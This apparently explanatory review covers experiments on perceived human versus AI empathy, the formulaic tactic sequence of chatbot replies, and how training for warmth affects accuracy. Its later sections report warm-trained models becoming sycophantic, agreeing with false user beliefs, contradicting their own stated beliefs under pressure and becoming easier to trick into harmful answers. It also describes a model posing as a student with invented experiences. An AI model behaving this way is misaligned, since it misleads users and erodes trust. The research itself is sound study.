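*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the label alone by using only AI-written replies. Across nine studies, 6,282 participants described an emotional situation and received a reply that the researchers attributed to a human or to an AI. People who believed that a human had replied found the reply more empathetic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. The effect appeared with short and long replies, and across different delays and models.

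In the first of these studies, 725 people wrote about a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds for a reply they believed either an AI or another participant was writing. GPT-4 wrote all the replies. Labeling a reply as human raised its empathy rating by a *d* of 0.34, which means that a random rating of a reply labeled human has about a 60% chance of being higher than a random rating of one labeled AI.

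Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated this study for a course with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 272 participants in the final analysis. The label effect was somewhat larger (*d* = 0.47), although the smaller sample makes that estimate less precise. Replies averaged 9.2 on a ten-point scale with the human label and 8.5 with the AI label, so people still found them very empathetic when they thought a chatbot had written them.

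People may rate AI-assisted medical advice as less empathetic even when a doctor is involved. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed people medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI or both together. The same advice seemed more empathetic with the human label than with the AI label (*d* = 0.27) or the joint label (*d* = 0.26), and ratings did not differ between the AI and joint labels. This suggests that when doctors edit AI drafts, telling patients about the software may make the doctors seem less empathetic.

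### Which effect is larger?

Experiments that vary both the true source and the label allow a direct comparison. Let *S* be the average lead of AI-written text over human-written text when both have the same label. Let *P* be the average drop in a text's rating when the label says "AI" instead of "human". If all the labels are true, the lead that remains for AI is

*S* − *P*

The penalty then applies to the AI text but not to the human text, so the AI stays ahead only if *S* is larger than *P*. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, the two were about equal.

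Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, ran two experiments of this kind and measured three components of empathy separately. They used 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a possible break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4. Raters judged whether the writer seemed to detect the friend's emotional state (cognitive empathy), to have similar emotions or experiences (affective empathy, which the paper calls "emotional") and to be motivated to engage empathetically (close to empathic concern, which the paper calls "motivational"). Raters also said whether they would be satisfied with the advice, as a measure of its overall quality.

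The table compares these results with those of Ovsyannikova and colleagues, who either hid the source or labelled both replies truthfully. For their experiments, *S* is the lead when the source was hidden, and *P* is how much truthful labels reduced that lead. All ratings are on five-point scales.

| Experiment | Quality rated | AI text's lead (*S*) | Drop from AI label (*P*) | AI's lead with true labels |
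|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, selected online workers | Compassion | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, crisis responders | Compassion | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | Overall quality | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | Cognitive empathy | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | Affective empathy | −0.10 | 0.13 | −0.23 |
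| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | Empathic concern | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Overall quality | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Affective empathy | About 0 | 0.33 | About −0.3 |

On every measure except affective empathy, the text mattered more than the label, and the label removed between a quarter and three-fifths of the AI's lead. In the second experiment by Festor and colleagues, GPT-4's advice also scored 0.67 points higher on cognitive empathy and 0.35 points higher on empathic concern, and the label had no statistically significant effect on either.

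Affective empathy is the exception because GPT-4's advice had no lead on that measure. When readers were told the true source, the human writers scored higher. Readers judged whether the author seemed to have similar emotions or experiences. Someone who knows that the author is a language model has a good reason to answer no, however warm the wording, so this result may not reflect prejudice against AI.

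Festor and colleagues found no statistically significant label effect on any measure in their first experiment, and they present this as a challenge to earlier research. However, the averages suggest a small effect. Average ratings were about 0.14 points lower with the AI label in all eight combinations of true source and quality rated. The label was also easy to miss. Of 931 participants, 288 could not correctly recall what the researchers had told them about the author, and the analysis excluded them.

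In the second experiment, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added a small picture of a person or a robot. The drop in overall quality rose from 0.17 to 0.31 points and the drop in affective empathy from 0.13 to 0.33, and both were now significant. The effect on empathic concern narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.012, where the researchers required less than 0.01). Readers seem to discount AI text more when its source stays visible. The researchers had chosen the advice that earlier readers thought most likely to be written by a human, so the penalty might be larger for text that sounds more like a chatbot.

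The label may matter more to people with a real problem. It cancelled the whole advantage of the AI text among recipients in the Bing Chat experiment, whereas the other experiments used raters who were not the recipients. The experiments differed in too many other ways, including the model, to be sure that the choice of raters is the reason.

In the therapy study, Hatch and colleagues also asked readers to guess who had written each reply. Readers did barely better than chance, guessing correctly for 56% of therapists' replies and 51% of ChatGPT's. Replies they attributed to a therapist averaged 29.5 out of 35, while those they attributed to ChatGPT averaged 23.8, a gap more than three times as large as the one between replies actually written by therapists and by ChatGPT. This larger gap is not necessarily a label effect, because readers who disliked a reply may have concluded that a machine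 wrote it.

### Labels that make no difference, or help the AI

In some settings the AI label doesn't measurably lower ratings. Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2026), in *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot*, showed 307 people a dating profile with ten answers to personal questions. A language model had written all the answers, but the researchers presented the potential partner as either a human or an AI. The label had no significant effect on how close participants felt to the partner or on their intimate interest. How good and how humanlike the answers seemed did matter.

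Unlike in the empathy studies, nobody had confided a problem, and the answers being judged were about the potential partner, not the reader. The sample may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. If half the participants saw each label, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of about 0.32, roughly the size that Rubin and colleagues found in their first study.

In other situations, people may feel better if they think the listener is a machine. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, asked 600 employed adults to imagine arriving late for work at a bookstore and played them a recording of a rude supervisor. Participants wrote about how this made them feel and then all heard the same supportive message. Half believed it came from a coworker, and half believed it came from an AI.

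| Rating from 1 to 5 | Coworker label | AI label | Difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of being judged | 3.45 | 3.00 | −0.44 |
| Anxiety | 3.73 | 3.19 | −0.57 |
| Stress | 3.39 | 2.97 | −0.37 |
| Negative feelings | 3.06 | 2.80 | −0.28 |

A second study, with 1,099 people, found the same pattern. Participants feared judgement from a stranger on a support hotline as much as from the coworker, so familiarity with the coworker was not the reason.

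These results are about the recipient's own feelings, so they don't contradict the finding that an AI label lowers perceived empathy. A message can seem less caring and still be easier to accept. The results do conflict with Rubin and colleagues' finding that people felt fewer negative emotions when they believed a human had replied. The situation may explain the difference, since an employee who has just been told off for being late might worry that a coworker will also blame them, while someone describing a bereavement has less reason to fear blame.

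Raveendhran and Foulk collected the data for both studies in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and people's ideas about AI have probably changed since then. In a third study in 2023, people talked in real time with a human or an AI about a bad encounter they had had, and fear of judgement was again lower with the AI.

### Why people still choose a human

In the experiments described so far, the researchers decided who would reply. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose. In the first two of their four studies, people imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked a card from either a "HUMAN" deck or an "AI" deck, read a reply that actually came from that source, and rated it.

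The third study used the situations and replies from the research that involved crisis responders and selected online workers. In the fourth, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose a source to reply to each. The researchers later gave each participant up to two of the requested replies, one from each source the participant had chosen.

| Study | Participants | Human writers | Choices of a human | AI's lead in empathy (7-point scale) | AI's lead in perceived effort (5-point scale) |
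|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Student research assistants | 57% | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 196 | Student research assistants | 58% | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 195 | Selected online workers and crisis responders | 62% | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 148 | Online workers, each answering one participant | 58% | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The empathy figure for the first study combines six ratings, including how comforted and validated people felt. In the other three studies, Wenger and colleagues separately measured how heard people felt, and AI led by nearly the same margins.

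The preference for humans was consistent but modest. People chose the AI about four times in ten, and in the fourth study 48% mostly chose a human while 26% mostly chose the AI. The true preference may be stronger, because people who choose between two decks 20 times may alternate out of curiosity, which pulls the average towards 50%.

The choices also affect the ratings. In the fourth study, people received AI replies only for the situations in which they had asked for one, so those who chose a human for all six never rated an AI reply. The ratings of AI therefore came from the people least likely to object to it, which may be why the AI stayed ahead in this study but only tied with humans in the Bing Chat experiment, where researchers assigned the source.

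The timing of the choice helps explain the result. When Ovsyannikova and colleagues showed people both replies, correctly labeled, participants preferred the AI's reply 57% of the time against selected online workers and 62% against crisis responders. When Wenger and colleagues used replies from the same collection but asked people to choose before reading, participants chose the AI only 38% of the time. They were deciding whom they wanted to hear from rather than comparing two texts, and someone can want to hear from a person while accepting that an AI would write a better reply.

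Low expectations of AI could also lead people to choose a human. In a pilot study, Raveendhran and Foulk asked 199 people how capable of empathy they expected humans and AI systems to be. The average ratings were 6.4 out of 7 for humans and 2.7 for AI. In their later studies, AI support exceeded people's expectations for empathy more than human support did, which made it seem more effective. If low expectations were the only reason people chose humans, they should switch to AI after a few good replies. Participants in the first two choice studies read a reply after every choice and still picked a human 57% to 58% of the time, but those figures are averages over all 20 rounds and could hide a change in the later ones.

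Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some participants in research by Rubin and colleagues were also willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply when a chatbot would have answered immediately.

### Does the effort behind a reply matter?

The psychologist Anat Perry offered an explanation for this preference before most of these experiments took place. In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, Perry (2023) argues that an AI gives up nothing to respond, so its response does not signal that the recipient particularly matters. A person has limited time and attention, and giving some to one person leaves less for others. In an interview with the Association for Psychological Science, Ong added that empathy between people builds a relationship in which the recipient can expect future help. The same words from a chatbot are not evidence of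 that commitment.

Three findings fit this account.

- Rubin and colleagues found that people who suspected a human of using AI rated the reply as less empathetic. The researchers had not suggested this, and an AI had in fact written every reply. Zhao's replication found a relationship in the same direction, but it was too weak to distinguish from chance.
- The label seems to matter more for sharing and caring than for understanding. In Zhao's data, the effect was significant for affective empathy and for empathic concern but not for cognitive empathy. Rubin and colleagues likewise found that replies emphasising emotional sharing and care produced most of the label effect. A calculation of what someone feels can be correct whether or not it cost anything, but caring implies some willingness to bear a cost.
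- People gave higher empathy ratings to replies that seemed to have taken more effort, and the relationship was stronger for human replies. In the second choice study, one extra point of perceived effort went with 1.00 extra point of empathy for a human reply and 0.59 for an AI reply.

The last finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who likes a reply may rate it highly on every question, including the one about effort. Participants in all four choice studies also thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. If they simply wanted the reply that took the most effort, they should have chosen the AI.

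Wenger and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the effort question as if the AI were a person. Participants may also have judged effort from the text, since a long and detailed reply looks like hard work. Perry's argument is about what the sender gives up to reply, which the effort question does not clearly measure.

A more general dislike of AI could also explain much of the evidence. Wenger and colleagues cite research in which people were reluctant to take AI advice on moral dilemmas and social issues, and accept that their own finding may be another example. But the penalty does not apply to every kind of text. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which an AI label did not make messages about public policy less persuasive. The effort account would predict this contrast, because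 an argument can be just as good whoever makes it, but one experiment on policy is limited evidence.

Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) point out in *In praise of empathic AI* that people ration empathy because it takes effort. People tire of empathising and tend to avoid it with strangers, whereas ChatGPT showed neither tendency in the researchers' informal tests. A person with nobody to talk to at night may be choosing between a chatbot's reply and no reply, but none of the choice studies offered those two options.

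Researchers could test the effort explanation more directly by showing everyone the same reply, attributing it to a human, and saying that this person spent either one minute or 20 minutes writing it. If effort matters, people told 20 minutes should find the reply more empathetic. A general dislike of AI would not produce this difference.

The human helpers in the choice studies were also strangers. They were online workers or research assistants who wrote one reply, which shows little commitment. If people value empathy partly as a sign of commitment, their preference for a human over an AI should be stronger when the human is a friend. Wenger and colleagues describe this comparison between friends and strangers as an open question.

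## What in a model's reply makes readers rate it as empathetic?

Wording seems to explain more of the models' high empathy ratings than length does. A typical model reply restates the person's problem, tells them their feelings make sense, and gives advice and information. Readers like such replies, but it is unclear which part raises the ratings. Training on human preferences probably encourages warm wording. Several experiments have found that making a model warmer can make it less accurate or less honest.

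### Longer replies

Readers may take a long reply as a sign of effort. Howcroft and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that limiting the length of a chatbot's replies lowers their perceived empathy. The Reddit study by Ayers and colleagues provides indirect evidence, since evaluators preferred ChatGPT's reply less often when the physician had written more. Soroudi and colleagues compared full and brief ChatGPT replies about breast reconstruction with replies from surgeons and other clinicians. Medical students rated the full replies significantly more empathetic than the clinicians' replies. They also rated the brief replies higher than the clinicians', but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.125). The study was small, so the brief replies may still have had some advantage.

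Length can't be the whole explanation, because models also outscore people who write just as much. For *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) paid 27 people with degrees in psychology or related fields to answer 101 Reddit posts about relationships, family, work, travel and mental health. They asked them to write as a close friend would and to give the best empathic response they could. The human replies averaged 234 words, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's. On a five-point scale for empathy, 500 online raters who did not know the source gave the human replies an average of 3.71 and GPT-4 Turbo's 4.18.

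Two other models wrote much less than the human writers and did as well as GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 3.1 averaged 147 words and a rating of 4.14, and Qwen2.5 averaged 166 words and 4.20. The models' leads over the human writers correspond to a *d* of 0.37 to 0.45, which means that a model's reply has about a 60% to 62% chance of outscoring a human one.

Two experiments suggest that readers rate a model's reply higher when its wording is warmer or more empathetic. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five models to write more warmly. People rated the retrained models' replies as warmer, even though they were shorter (an average of 734 characters, down from 877). In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write an empathetic and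 a non-empathetic answer to the same question, with similar length and content. People generally rated the empathetic answer higher.

### Ten ways to express empathy

To study the wording of the replies, Gueorguieva and colleagues divided them into ten "tactics" drawn from earlier research and from the replies themselves.

| Tactic | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | Reacts with their own feelings | "I'm so sorry" |
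| Empowerment | Praises the person's strength or worth | "You've got this" |
| Validation | Treats the person's feelings as normal or justified | "That makes sense" |
| Information | Gives facts or points to resources | "Flying is the safest form of travel" |
| Paraphrasing | Restates the person's situation or feelings | "It sounds like you…" |
| Reappraisal | Suggests another way to see the situation | "It wasn't your fault" |
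| Self-disclosure | Describes a similar experience of their own | "That happened to me too" |
| Advice | Suggests something to do | "You could try…" |
| Assistance | Offers to help personally | "I can look into this for you" |
| Questioning | Asks about the person's situation or feelings | "What happened?" |

Three people labelled each phrase in a trial set of 100 replies. They agreed well on which tactics a sentence contained (0.78, where 1 is perfect), and one of them then labelled the remaining replies. They agreed less on the order of tactics. Sequences had about 11 tactics, and turning one person's sequence into another's took 3.7 changes on average.

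Models and people both used between five and six different tactics per reply, but the models, unlike the people, used nearly the same ones every time. GPT-4 Turbo paraphrased in all of its replies, gave advice in 96%, gave information in 94% and validated in 90%. The models also used tactics more often, 6.6 to 7.1 times per 100 words, compared with 5.2 for the human writers.

The models rarely or never used some tactics that were common in the human replies. Of the human replies, 17% described the writer's own experience, but none of the three models' replies did. No model asked a question in more than about 11% of its replies, and GPT-4 Turbo never offered to help personally. A model that claimed to have been through a divorce would be deceiving the reader, so developers have a good reason to prevent self-disclosure. Asking so few questions is harder to justify, although a model that gives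 only one reply can't use the answer.

### The usual order

Gueorguieva and colleagues then looked for a recurring sequence and found one that fitted most of the models' replies:

1. An emotional expression (optional).
2. Paraphrasing and validation, in any order and any number of times.
3. An emotional expression or a statement of empowerment (optional).
4. Advice, information and paraphrasing, in any order.
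5. Validation, emotional expression, empowerment and reappraisal, in any order.

Steps 4, 5 and 4 then repeat. Suppose someone writes that they have failed their driving test for the third time, cried in front of the examiner and feel stupid because all their friends can drive. A reply that follows the sequence might go like this:

| Words in the reply | Tactic | Step |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry" | Emotional expression | 1 |
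| "that today's test ended in tears." | Paraphrasing | 2 |
| "It's completely understandable" | Validation | 2 |
| "that you feel embarrassed when your friends are already driving." | Paraphrasing | 2 |
| "You could go through the examiner's notes and practise only the faults they marked." | Advice | 4 |
| "Nerves can make people forget things they do well in lessons." | Information | 4 |
| "One bad drive says nothing about how clever you are." | Reappraisal | 5 |
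| "Before the next test, try a mock exam with an instructor you don't know." | Advice | 4 again |
| "You've kept going after two setbacks, and that takes courage." | Empowerment | 5 again |
| "Some test centres also release cancelled slots at short notice." | Information | 4 again |

A friend might write instead: "Oh no. I failed four times, and once I hit a bollard. What did they mark you down for? I'm free on Sunday if you want to practise in my car." That reply moves from emotional expression to self-disclosure, a question and an offer of help, so it doesn't fit the sequence, though the learner may still prefer it.

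In a second study, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested the same sequence on newer models and 1,000 other Reddit posts. They used the top-voted comment of at least 100 words under each post as the human reply. In the table, the opening is steps 1 to 4. A reply fits the full sequence if it contains all the steps, or if a shorter version of the sequence covers the whole reply.

| Writer | Average words | Empathy rating | Replies that fit the opening | Replies that fit the full sequence |
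|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid writers with psychology backgrounds | 234 | 3.71 | 61% | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 4.18 | 88% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 | 147 | 4.14 | 92% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 | 166 | 4.20 | 91% | 90% |
| Reddit commenters | 183 | Not rated | 12% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 179 | Not rated | 72% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 | 168 | Not rated | 88% | 83% |
| Qwen3 | 120 | Not rated | 62% | 60% |

When a model's reply fitted the full sequence, the sequence covered 81% to 92% of it on average.

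The gap between models and people is large, but the sequence is loosely defined. Paraphrasing counts as both step 2 and step 4, so a reply that validates and then paraphrases fits the opening without giving any advice or information. Of Llama 3.3's replies, 88% fitted the opening, though at most 74% contained advice or information. The sequence also leaves out self-disclosure, questions and offers of help. Since 68% of the Reddit comments disclosed a personal experience, many of them were very unlikely to fit it.

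The labels in the second study are also less reliable, because a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assigned them. When the researchers checked its labels against the human labels from the first study, it scored 0.70 out of 1 on average, but only 0.59 for validation and 0.45 for reappraisal. The results for the sequence may be more reliable than those for single tactics, because confusing two tactics from the same step would not change whether a reply fits the sequence.

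These results describe what models write, but they don't establish that the sequence causes the high ratings. One simple check is to compare ratings among the paid writers' 290 replies. About 117 of them fitted the full sequence, and raters should have scored those higher than the rest if the sequence matters. A stronger test would rearrange or remove the tactics in a single reply, keep its length constant, and ask different people to rate each version.

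The Reddit comments suggest that people also like replies that don't follow the sequence. Each was the top-voted comment under its post, and 94% didn't follow it. But votes also depend on how early a comment appears and how entertaining it is, so they are not a measure of empathy.

A fixed sequence can also work badly in some situations. Gueorguieva and colleagues quote a GPT-4 Turbo reply to someone whose rage at a computer game had led to self-harm. After the usual paraphrasing and validation, the reply lists six strategies, starting with time limits and ending with seeing a therapist or counsellor.

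### The average of many human replies

To explain how a model without feelings could write such well-liked replies, the psychologist Mark Thornton compares them to the "wisdom of the crowd" in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (Thornton, 2026). In 1906, the statistician Francis Galton collected hundreds of guesses about the weight of an animal at a livestock fair. The guesses varied widely, but their average was very close to the true weight because the high guesses cancelled out the low ones.

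Supportive replies also have faults that vary by writer. One person is curt, another turns the conversation to their own divorce, and a third lectures. A model trained to predict likely text tends to write what many people would say and omit what only one would. Thornton told the Association for Psychological Science that this "wears off the sharp edges of individual human responses". He sees the result as a synthesis of human empathy, no more superhuman than the average of the guesses at the fair.

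Averaging removes only the errors that people don't share. If individual errors have a standard deviation of σ and any two people's errors correlate at ρ, then the average of *n* guesses has an error with a standard deviation of

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

With 400 guesses and a standard deviation of 40 kg, the average is typically off by 2 kg if the errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average is off by about 20 kg, and adding more guesses hardly helps. Thornton's account therefore implies that models should keep the faults most people share. Giving advice without first asking a question may be one of them. The paid writers gave advice in 89% of their replies, and the models did so about as often.

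Other results from Gueorguieva and colleagues also fit the account. The models and the paid writers used the same tactics most often, and the two rankings of tactics had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models' replies varied less than people's, as averages vary less than individual cases. The standard deviation of reply length was 8 words for GPT-4o and 99 for the Reddit commenters.

The Reddit comments fit the averaging explanation less well. If models simply averaged how people comfort strangers online, their replies should include a lot of self-disclosure and probably some sarcasm and blame. The three models in the first study never used self-disclosure. Models write more like people with psychology degrees than like forum users, so something besides averaging must have selected that style, most likely later training.

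Three results would count against Thornton's explanation:

- **A model trained only to predict text writes much less empathetic replies than the finished chatbot.** This would suggest that the advantage comes mainly from later training.
- **Combining human replies doesn't help.** Researchers could ask 20 people to answer the same message and have an editor merge their replies, keeping what most of them said. If averaging is the cause, the merged reply should score about as high as a model's.
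- **Models regularly beat the best human replies.** The average guess at a fair beats most guesses but rarely the single best one. GPT-4 outscored the writers whom Ovsyannikova and colleagues had selected for their compassionate replies, but those were five writers out of ten, which is a mild selection. Beating the best of 100 replies to the same message would be much harder to explain by averaging.

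Matthew Groh, a researcher at Northwestern University, says in the university's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) that models were trained on many attempts to make someone feel heard and have learned the "grammar and idioms of empathic expression". This related explanation doesn't depend on averaging everyone's replies, because a model could learn the idioms from good examples in particular, such as counselling manuals.

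### How preference training rewards warmth

In a common version of preference training, the developer uses people's choices between pairs of answers to fit a scoring model. It gives each answer a score *r*, so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

The developer then trains the chat model to write answers that score higher. Suppose people choose the warmer of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time. The warmer answer's score is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The preference is mild, but training applies it to every emotional message, so the model can come to open routinely with phrases such as "That sounds exhausting."

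The same process can favour a worse answer. Suppose that people often miss a certain factual error, and choose the correct answer only 55% of the time when the tone is the same. Being correct then adds 0.20 to an answer's score. If the effects of warmth and correctness add up, a warm answer containing the error scores 0.21 higher than a plain correct one, and people would choose it about 55% of the time. These numbers are invented, but *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025, first version) cites earlier research in which training on human preferences made models more helpful but less factually accurate.

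Shi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward for empathy plus terms for length and quality. Its replies became more empathetic, but it recalled facts less well, contradicted its own beliefs more often and became slightly more sycophantic. They trained one model once, so the result is preliminary.

### The accuracy cost of warmth

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the main experiment on whether warmth itself makes models less accurate. They took 1,617 real chatbot conversations, rewrote each chatbot reply to be warmer while trying to keep its content, and trained five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. They then asked the original and the warm models questions with known answers.

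Warm models had higher error rates than the original models, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average increase was 7.4 points after adjusting for model and task. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users said they felt sad, and to about 11 points when they stated a false belief. In one example, a user who felt down suggested that the Earth was flat, and the warm model answered "You're right". In a medical example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a warm model called coughing to prevent a heart attack "an interesting response", though most models call the idea a hoax.

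Retraining in any style can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, except that the smallest one did worse on general knowledge.

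Shi and colleagues argue that separating the effect of warmth from the effect of the training conversations requires a model trained on the same conversations with their tone unchanged. They trained three small models on a larger set of similar conversations, with either neutral or warm replies. They also built a second training set from material that resembled the test questions. The first three rows of the table average the changes on the misconception, trivia and medical tests that both teams used. The honesty test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states without pressure.

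| Change in percentage points | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy, neutral replies to general conversations | −4.3 | −5.7 | −9.0 |
| Factual accuracy, warm replies to general conversations | −6.0 | −6.3 | −5.3 |
| Factual accuracy, warm replies to test-like questions | 0.0 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Honesty, warm replies to test-like questions | −23 | −9 | −13 |
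| Honesty, tone varied by topic, test-like questions | −8 | +20 | −6 |

In Shi and colleagues' experiment, neutral retraining reduced factual accuracy about as much as warm retraining did, which supports their argument. But their neutral training also cut two models' arithmetic scores by 14 and 27 points, whereas warm training in the earlier experiment left arithmetic intact, so the two experiments may have damaged the models in different ways. Shi and colleagues' models also agreed with the user on about 95% of the sycophancy questions before any retraining, so that test could not have shown much of an increase.

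Their honesty results suggest that training for warmth can make models less honest. Training on uniformly warm replies to test-like material barely changed factual accuracy but lowered honesty in all three models, each time by more than training on replies whose tone varied by topic. The exact figures are unreliable because the honesty test has only 125 questions and Qwen3's honesty score rose by more than 30 points after both kinds of general retraining. Warm training on the test-like material either lowered the models' scores on a mental health empathy test or raised them only slightly, so its small effect on accuracy may partly reflect a small change in warmth.

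A model can be instructed to be warm instead of being retrained, but instructions can also reduce accuracy. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the warmth instructions from the earlier study, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. An instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts avoided this loss. The effect varied by model. With the warmth instructions, Llama's arithmetic improved but its medical reasoning score halved. Ibrahim and colleagues also found smaller and less consistent losses from instructions than from retraining.

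Findings on related traits are also mixed. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), nine of 13 models were more sycophantic when they played more agreeable characters, but one showed a moderate tendency the other way. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that training models to be warm also made them easier to trick into giving harmful answers, and examines whether better training data can prevent this.

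Together, the experiments suggest that uniform warmth can make a model less accurate, though the size of the effect depends on the model, the training data and the task. A high empathy rating can hide this loss of accuracy because raters often can't check the facts. Friendly wording may also make errors harder to notice. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was wrong.

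### Do readers tire of the pattern?

A reader can't tell from one reply that a model's other replies have the same structure. Each rater in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study saw four to eight replies, including at least one by a person, and each reply answered a different post. A regular user of one chatbot could see the same structure hundreds of times. The researchers expect it to become noticeable after several interactions, but they have no data on this.

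Familiarity could also have the opposite effect. The researchers suggest that people may come to expect the pattern and start using it themselves, and that a friend's unstructured message might then seem less caring. A chatbot that remembers its user might also vary its replies to suit that person, but the six models in the study, all from 2025 or earlier, had no memory of earlier conversations.

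To test whether people tire of the usual sequence of tactics, researchers would need the same people to bring their own problems to a chatbot over several weeks. Half would get replies that follow the sequence, and half would get replies of the same length with varied tactics, including more questions. If people do tire of it, ratings should fall faster in the first group. Researchers should also record who stops using the chatbot, because the average rating could stay high if the most bored users leave.

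## Do the results hold in live conversation and beyond written text?

Most of the ratings described so far are of a single written reply, often judged by someone who had not asked for it. In a conversation, the other person reacts, and a clumsy reply affects what follows. Studies closer to live conversation usually find that models do as well as people or moderately better. However, many of the "conversations" in this research contain no live exchange, and voice systems respond much less well to a speaker's tone than to the words.

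### Getting to know a partner

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies with 492 students in Germany. The studies used a text version of the Fast Friends procedure, in which two strangers get to know each other by answering the same series of questions. Participants answered eight questions and read their partner's answer after each one. Some got small-talk questions, and others got "deep-talk" questions on subjects such as their most treasured memory. Participants then picked one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles to show how close they felt to their partner.

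The partner never responded to what a participant wrote, because the researchers had collected all the partners' answers in advance. In February 2024 they asked PaLM 2, a Google model, to invent six students and answer the questions as each of them. The human answers came from six real students, picked at random from 20 who had answered the questions in a laboratory, with a suggested limit of 90 seconds per question. Random pauses of three to ten seconds made the exchange seem live. This design treats both kinds of partner alike, but it prevents the human partners from picking up on what the other person has just said, as good listeners do.

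When participants believed their partner was human, they felt closer in deep talk if the answers came from the AI (4.48) than if they came from a human (3.85). This is a *d* of about 0.36, or a 60% chance that a randomly chosen participant who received the AI's answers felt closer than one who received a human's. In small talk the human answers scored higher (4.33 compared with 3.82), but the difference was not statistically significant.

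The second study repeated the deep-talk version, but some participants believed they had an AI partner. The figures for the AI label in this table are calculated from the published averages for larger groups.

| Closeness after deep talk (1 to 9) | Partner labelled human | Partner labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answers | 4.48 | About 3.7 |
| Human answers | 3.85 | About 3.7 |

The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The averages fit that description, but the label's effect on the AI's lead was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.155), so the study doesn't settle whether the lead disappears under an AI label or only shrinks. When the labels were truthful, AI and human partners did about equally well, much as in the Bing Chat experiment by Yin and colleagues. People who believed they had an AI partner still felt about one point closer to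 their partner by the end.

Kleinert and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to self-disclosure, which they measured with software that counts words about oneself, emotions and social life. The AI's answers scored 38, and the human answers, which were of similar length, scored 32. Participants also felt closer to partners whose answers scored higher, although the correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in closeness. With only six AI partners and six human ones, another difference between the two sets of answers, such as more polished writing, could have produced the same pattern.

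The AI's disclosures were also fictional. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that when models reply to people's problems as themselves, they rarely or never describe experiences of their own. PaLM 2 described such experiences because the researchers had asked it to play a student. The result shows that a model can create closeness by posing as a person with a past, but it is weaker evidence about a chatbot that says it is an AI.

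Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, describes two experiments by Alessia Telari and her colleagues with a chatbot that replied to participants. In one, 163 people in Italy chatted with it for eight minutes about anything they liked. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be warm and empathetic with some participants and factual and unemotional with others, and left it on its default setting for the rest. People who got the warm version were more satisfied and felt closer to the chatbot and a greater sense of belonging. The default version did about as well as the factual one.

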